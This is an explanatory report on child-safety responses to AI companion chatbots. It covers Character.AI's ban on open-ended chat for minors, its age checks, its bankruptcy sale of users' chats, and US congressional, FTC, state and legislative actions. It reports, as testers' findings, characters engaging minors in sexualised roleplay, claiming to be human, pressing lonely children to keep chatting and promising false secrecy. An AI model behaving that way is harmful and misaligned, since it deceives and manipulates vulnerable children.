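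The company promised teenagers other ways to use characters, such as making videos, stories and streams. They could also still generate images within safety limits and read their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. A teenager who had taken part in sexualised roleplay before the ban could therefore presumably still read it.

Character.AI cited recent news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the decision. The regulators included the Federal Trade Commission, which had opened an inquiry the month before. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said the reports and questions concerned the content teenagers might encounter and the effects of open-ended chat in general, "even when content controls work perfectly".

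The second concern would remain even if a perfect filter had stopped the sexual scenes in the two groups' tests, because a character could still have claimed to be human or asked a lonely child to spend more time with it. The researchers found that the characters answered every message and that Character.AI set no clear end to a conversation. All the adult testers said they had felt some compulsion to continue longer than they intended. Removing open-ended chat deals with both concerns if the company knows which users are minors.

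As of August 2025, Character.AI did not verify age for any account. With the ban, it introduced an age-assurance system that combined its own software with outside tools, including those of the identity-checking company Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. At first the company estimated age partly from the type of character a user chose to talk to. This method may mistake a 16-year-old who prefers characters popular with adults for an adult, or lock out an adult who likes children's cartoons until they prove their age.

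SiliconANGLE put the share of users affected at about 10%. That figure probably leaves out many children who had signed up as adults.

No published test comparable to the September 2025 study appears to have checked whether the ban held. In October 2026, forty attorneys general objected that the restrictions were voluntary and incomplete, and warned that users could get around them and that a new owner could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

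### The bankruptcy and the sale of users' chats

The attorneys general were thinking about a new owner because Character.AI was for sale. On 12 October 2026 it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company deal with its debts and sell assets under court supervision. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Legal fees contributed, but the company also earned too little to cover the cost of running its service.

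The assets for sale included users' conversations. Garcia had warned the Senate in September 2025 about chatbots with a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). When consumer groups tested the service, a character presented as a therapist promised to keep whatever they shared "just between you and me". Jones (2026) quotes the exchange in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* and argues that the court should have paused the sale.

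The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for an independent ombudsman to advise the court on users' privacy. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard contract for bidders then left out all nine conditions the states had set.

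In mid-November Character.AI chose an opening bidder, a one-day-old company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which offered $10 million for the app and its user data. The judge accepted the bid on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. The backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

By then, 42 attorneys general had objected to the sale, which they said covered the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) says a buyer would not have had to delete users' data on request. The account figures came from Character.AI's own records, which Kentucky had cited in its lawsuit against the company.

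The attorneys general quoted the promise in Character.AI's privacy policy not to sell personal information, while the company argued that the policy allowed it to transfer data along with the business. The company has a practical point, because users would lose their characters and chat histories if the new owner did not receive them. But that does not explain why the buyer should be free to refuse deletion requests.

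Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney, which had objected to Meta AI's use of its characters in 2025, won a separate $20 million deal that includes a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

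The terms now exclude the accounts and data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). This meets a central part of the states' objection, but it again depends on knowing users' ages. The chats of children who registered as adults will be transferred with everyone else's unless Character.AI has identified those children as minors. The announcement does not say whether the company will delete the data it holds back.

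The buyer will also receive the AI models. Jones argues that the company may have built its core assets from data it had no legal right to collect or use. If the company trained the models on minors' conversations, withholding the accounts from the buyer would not remove what the models had learned from those conversations.

Character.AI says the new owner is committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards, but the announcement does not mention the ban on open-ended chat for minors. As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved the sale but had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete both deals around the end of the month.

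## What regulators, attorneys general and legislators did

Officials first responded to the Journal's article with letters, which did not compel detailed answers. Binding orders, lawsuits and new state laws followed over the next year.

### Congress's inquiries

Three days after the article, Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal told Mark Zuckerberg to stop offering any chatbot that could have a sexual or romantic conversation with a minor. They asked Meta to provide, by 13 May 2025, its communications about the decisions behind its chatbots, though individual senators cannot compel a company to hand over documents. They also cited the findings as a reason to pass their Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on platforms' duties to children.

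Senator Josh Hawley chairs the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which can seek subpoenas. On 15 August 2025, the day after Reuters described Meta's Content Risk Standards, he announced an investigation into whether Meta's chatbots enabled criminal harm to children and whether the company had misled the public or regulators. Meta repeated in response that its policies prohibited sexualised roleplay between adults and minors, according to NDTV's *Meta Faces Probe Over AI Chatbot's "Romantic" Talk With Children*.

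Hawley (2025) demanded every draft and final version of the standards by 19 September. He also wanted Meta's enforcement guides, its instructions to the people who evaluated replies, its safety reviews and red-team reports, and anything senior leaders had seen about the risks. He asked what Meta did when it did not know a user's age, and who had decided to remove the passages on children. The evaluators' instructions would be especially useful because they would show how contractors applied the rule on romance when judging replies.

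Senator Edward Markey urged Meta in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether, and repeated the request on 8 September 2025. Markey (2025) asked whether a chatbot would stop or flag a conversation if the user said they were under 13. He also pointed out that Meta had confirmed in 2023 that it trained its models on teenagers' conversations, and asked it to commit to stopping.

Hawley's subcommittee heard from three parents that month. Zuckerberg declined to testify, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). On 18 September, Hawley extended the investigation to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, and sent Meta a longer set of questions, due by 17 October.

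Some of these questions were about figures that outside testers could not obtain. In the annex to his second letter, *Hawley Letter to Meta* (2025), Hawley asked how many users were under 18 and requested every instance in which a chatbot had encouraged or failed to block sexual interactions with young users. He also asked how many people had entered a birthdate under 13 and changed it to an older one within an hour. That count would give a rough minimum for the number of children registered with a false age.

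BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* reports that Meta handed over some material, including internal risk assessments, but missed the deadline for full compliance. It also reports that senators called the response incomplete and that Hawley raised the possibility of subpoenas, but it does not list the documents. In March 2026, Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) complained that Meta had not fully answered five other letters, on subjects such as whistleblowers and its virtual-reality platform. They did not mention the August request, so it is unclear whether Meta had satisfied it.

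The subcommittee does not appear to have published any findings about Meta's chatbots. So far the public has learned more about the company's internal decisions from New Mexico's lawsuit than from Congress.

### The Federal Trade Commission's study

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, voted 3–0 to order seven companies to answer its questions: Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Meta, Instagram (which Meta owns), OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

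The agency used section 6(b) of its founding act, which lets it require companies to report on how they do business even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. Receiving such an order does not mean a company has been charged. To bring a charge, the agency would have to file a complaint alleging a specific violation, which the company could then contest.

The companies had to explain how they develop and approve characters, test for harm before and after release, and reduce harm to children. They also had to describe what they tell parents about risks and the intended audience, how they enforce age limits, and how they use or share personal information from conversations, according to Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. The question about approving characters applies to the schoolchild personas that Meta had approved and recommended.

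Two commissioners issued separate statements. In one, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), the commissioner referred to reports that companies' employees might have warned them about deploying companion chatbots without doing enough to protect young users. The Journal reported in April that Meta's staff had given such warnings.

The FTC's study had still not produced a report by late June 2026. Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chairman, said the report would also inform its enforcement strategy, according to Miller and Swift (2026) in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*. They write that the legislative debate revolves around anecdotes and high-profile incidents. If the FTC obtained company figures on how often real minors receive sexual replies, publishing them could give that debate better evidence.

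### The attorneys general

An attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer and can investigate and sue companies under consumer-protection law. Twenty-eight attorney general offices wrote to Meta on 27 May 2025 and gave it until 10 June to answer six questions. South Carolina Attorney General Alan Wilson and the other signatories asked whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow romantic or sexual roleplay, whether minors could still use it, and whether it still involved characters presented as under 18.

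They also noted that Meta told parents in its guide that its AI tools were available to everyone, but did not mention companionship or romantic roleplay there. Consumer-protection law covers misleading statements about a product, so a state can base a case on a difference between what a company told parents and what its product did, without showing that a particular child was harmed.

In late August, after the Reuters article, 44 attorneys general called on AI companies to adopt stronger protections for children. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton had opened an inquiry on 18 August into whether Meta AI Studio and Character.AI had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental-health tools. He had begun investigating Character.AI in December 2024 over its handling of minors' privacy and safety. Neither investigation is a finding that a company broke the law.

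Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, who had signed the May letter to Meta, went to court against Character.AI. His complaint, dated 8 January 2026, names the company and its two founders. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) sets out its five counts:

- deceptive or unfair practices, including claims that the service was safe and suitable for children;
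- unfair collection and exploitation of children's data;
- violations of a state data-protection law that took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires parental consent for data from known children under 13;
- violations of two other Kentucky statutes and two sections of the state constitution;
- unjust enrichment, meaning profit that the defendants should not be allowed to keep.

Kentucky alleges that the service exposed minors to sexual content and attracted children with characters modelled on *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. It also alleges "on information and belief" that the age checks introduced in late 2025 do not work. This legal phrase means that Kentucky believes the claim but cannot yet prove it from direct knowledge.

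The state wants the court to permanently ban the alleged practices and make the defendants give up their profits and pay $2,000 for each wilful violation. The total would depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation, as it did in New Mexico's case against Meta.

No court appears to have ruled on Kentucky's allegations, and Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 complicates the case. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits, but a state can usually continue a case that enforces its consumer-protection laws. To collect a money penalty, however, the state would have to compete with other creditors in the bankruptcy.

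### California's SB 243

California passed SB 243, a law specifically for companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and most of its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* law (2025) applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service or similar business tasks, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. Character.AI's characters clearly fit the definition. Meta AI probably does too, since it takes on roles and is not used only for practical tasks.

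Some duties apply whatever the user's age. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is artificial. The operator must also maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

The operator has three further duties when it "knows" that a user is a minor. It must tell the user that they are talking to an AI. During continuing use, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct".

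The last duty is narrow, because written roleplay is not an image and a character can describe a sexual scene without directly telling a child to do anything. A family could argue that inviting a child into the scene is enough to breach the duty, because the federal definition that California borrowed includes simulated acts. But the law does not mention romance, so it might not cover much of the conduct that the Journal and the two child-safety groups recorded.

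Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on referrals to crisis services and procedures on suicide. The reports will not cover sexual conversations with minors.

SB 300, a second bill titled *Companion chatbots*, would amend the section that contains these duties. It was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July 2026.

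### The GUARD Act

Hawley, Blumenthal and other senators proposed a much stricter federal law on 28 October 2025, the day before Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would prohibit minors from using AI companions. The Judiciary Committee rewrote the bill before sending it to the full Senate, and this description is based on the revised text of May 2026.

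To count as an AI companion, a chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user. It must also either (a) show persistent affection or respond to the user's emotional disclosures, or (b) present a lasting persona and hold itself out as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. Most Character.AI characters plainly fit this definition. Meta AI is harder to classify because it is a general assistant that may act as a companion in one conversation and help with algebra in the next.

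Companies would have to freeze existing AI companion accounts on the day the law took effect and restore them only after verifying that the user was an adult. They would also have to check new users and repeat the checks periodically. They could use an identity document, age information from a bank, phone or app-store account, or another commercially reasonable method. Typing in a birthdate would not be enough.

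The original bill would have required accounts and age checks for every AI chatbot. The revised bill would require them only for companion chatbots, but all chatbots would still have to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are not human.

A company that broke the bill's rules on age checks, disclosure or access for minors could have to pay up to $250,000 per violation. The bill would also make it a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $250,000, to make a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or erotically describes such conduct to them. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop violations of the civil rules. Unlike SB 243, the bill does not give families a right to sue.

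### A 15-year-old with an adult's birthdate

After Meta's first changes, the Journal tested a situation much like that of a 15-year-old who registers as an adult, starts a romantic conversation with a character and then mentions their true age.

SB 243's duties for minors apply only if the company now "knows" that the user is a minor, and the law does not define "knows." The teenager's lawyer could point out that the company received and processed the statement. The company could reply that no employee read it and that teenagers in fiction also state their ages. Even if a court rejected the company's view, the teenager could still use the chatbot, with reminders and some protection from sexual content.

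Under the GUARD Act, the false birthdate would no longer be enough to open the account. An effective age check would keep the teenager out before any conversation began. But a 15-year-old might pass the check by using a parent's identity document or phone account. The ban depends on the result of the check, so it would not automatically apply if the teenager later told the character their age. That statement could still matter for the criminal offence, since a company that ignored many such statements might be acting with reckless disregard.

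California's approach gives companies an incentive to avoid learning users' ages, unless courts interpret "knowledge" broadly. The federal bill would remove much of that incentive, but it would require adults to prove their age to use a companion chatbot.

### Federal bills and state laws by December 2026

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, by 22 votes to 0 according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the vote (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill was still pending before the full Senate in June (PYMNTS, *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors as Federal Action Remains*, 2026).

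Other senators proposed less restrictive rules. The CHATBOT Act, which Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April, centres on parental controls. John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act on 23 June, with provisions on safety, privacy and parents' powers, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A July bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would prohibit chatbots from having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). It would cover the romantic roleplay that SB 243 leaves out, without banning every companion chatbot.

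On 29 June the House of Representatives passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes a requirement that chatbots disclose they are AI, but mentions no ban on companion chatbots for minors. The package omits the "duty of care" in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to design their products with children's safety as a primary consideration.

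In August a Senate committee advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots, setting up a clash with the House package, which several senators had called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. None of these federal bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.

States moved faster, and by June at least seven had restricted how chatbots interact with minors, including California, Idaho, Oregon, Washington, Connecticut and Colorado (MLex, 2026). Washington's law, HB 2225, requires AI disclosures and prohibits chatbots from generating sexually explicit content for minors. According to PYMNTS, that prohibition is broader than California's, which covers only images and direct encouragement.

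### Age checks, bans and their critics

Reliable age checks need information about adults as well as children. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that the revised GUARD Act still ties verification to people's real identities. Millions of Americans lack current government identification or an account at a major bank, and others may stop using chatbot services rather than give up their anonymity.

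The bill partly addressed this concern. Companies could collect only the data needed for the check, would have to encrypt it in transit and could not sell or share it. They could also use another commercially reasonable method, which might not require an identity document. These rules would reduce the consequences of collecting sensitive data, but the data could still leak, and repeated checks would make it harder to delete early.

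Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) suggests a different method in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Parents could set a "child flag" on a phone or computer, and services with age-restricted content would have to check for it. The 15-year-old in the example would then count as a minor despite the false birthdate, and adults would not have to identify themselves. But the method would fail for children who use someone else's device or whose parents never set the flag.

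The bill also raises a free-speech problem. Civil-liberties groups criticised its language as too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. EFF accepts that the new definition of a companion is narrower but considers it unclear in borderline cases. A company that cannot tell whether its general assistant counts as a companion may check everyone's age or remove harmless features to be safe.

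Supporters anticipated a constitutional challenge. In the bill's findings, they describe protecting children from these companions as a "compelling governmental interest", the standard courts use to review the strictest limits on speech. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography websites. That decision helps the case for age checks on sexual chatbots more than the case for banning companions whose conversations are mostly not sexual. Judge Conway's ruling in the Garcia case left open whether chatbot output is protected speech.

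Ambrose also objects that bans would cut children off from useful tools, and favours parental controls because families differ. This objection was stronger against proposals that cover all chatbots. The revised GUARD Act would let a teenager keep using a chatbot for homework, as long as it did not qualify as a companion. Markey, who wants minors kept off Meta's chatbots, accepts that chatbots may offer real benefits with proper oversight, but argues that Meta should first show that they are safe. Parental controls have critics too. Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026) opposes the Cruz and Schatz bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

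Companies also warn that different rules in each state are costly to follow, and Ambrose expects such a patchwork to protect children poorly. He counted nearly 100 state bills specifically about chatbots by August 2026. Lisa Callan, who sponsored Washington's law, agreed that national rules would be better but said that "we can't wait". The GUARD Act would still let state rules differ, because it preserves state laws that protect users at least as well as it does. Supporters of the House package describe it as a minimum that states can exceed, but 44 attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger protections.

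The companies are also trying to influence state laws. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies want rules that exempt some of their key products. An exemption for general assistants would matter to minors on Meta's apps because it could exempt Meta AI.
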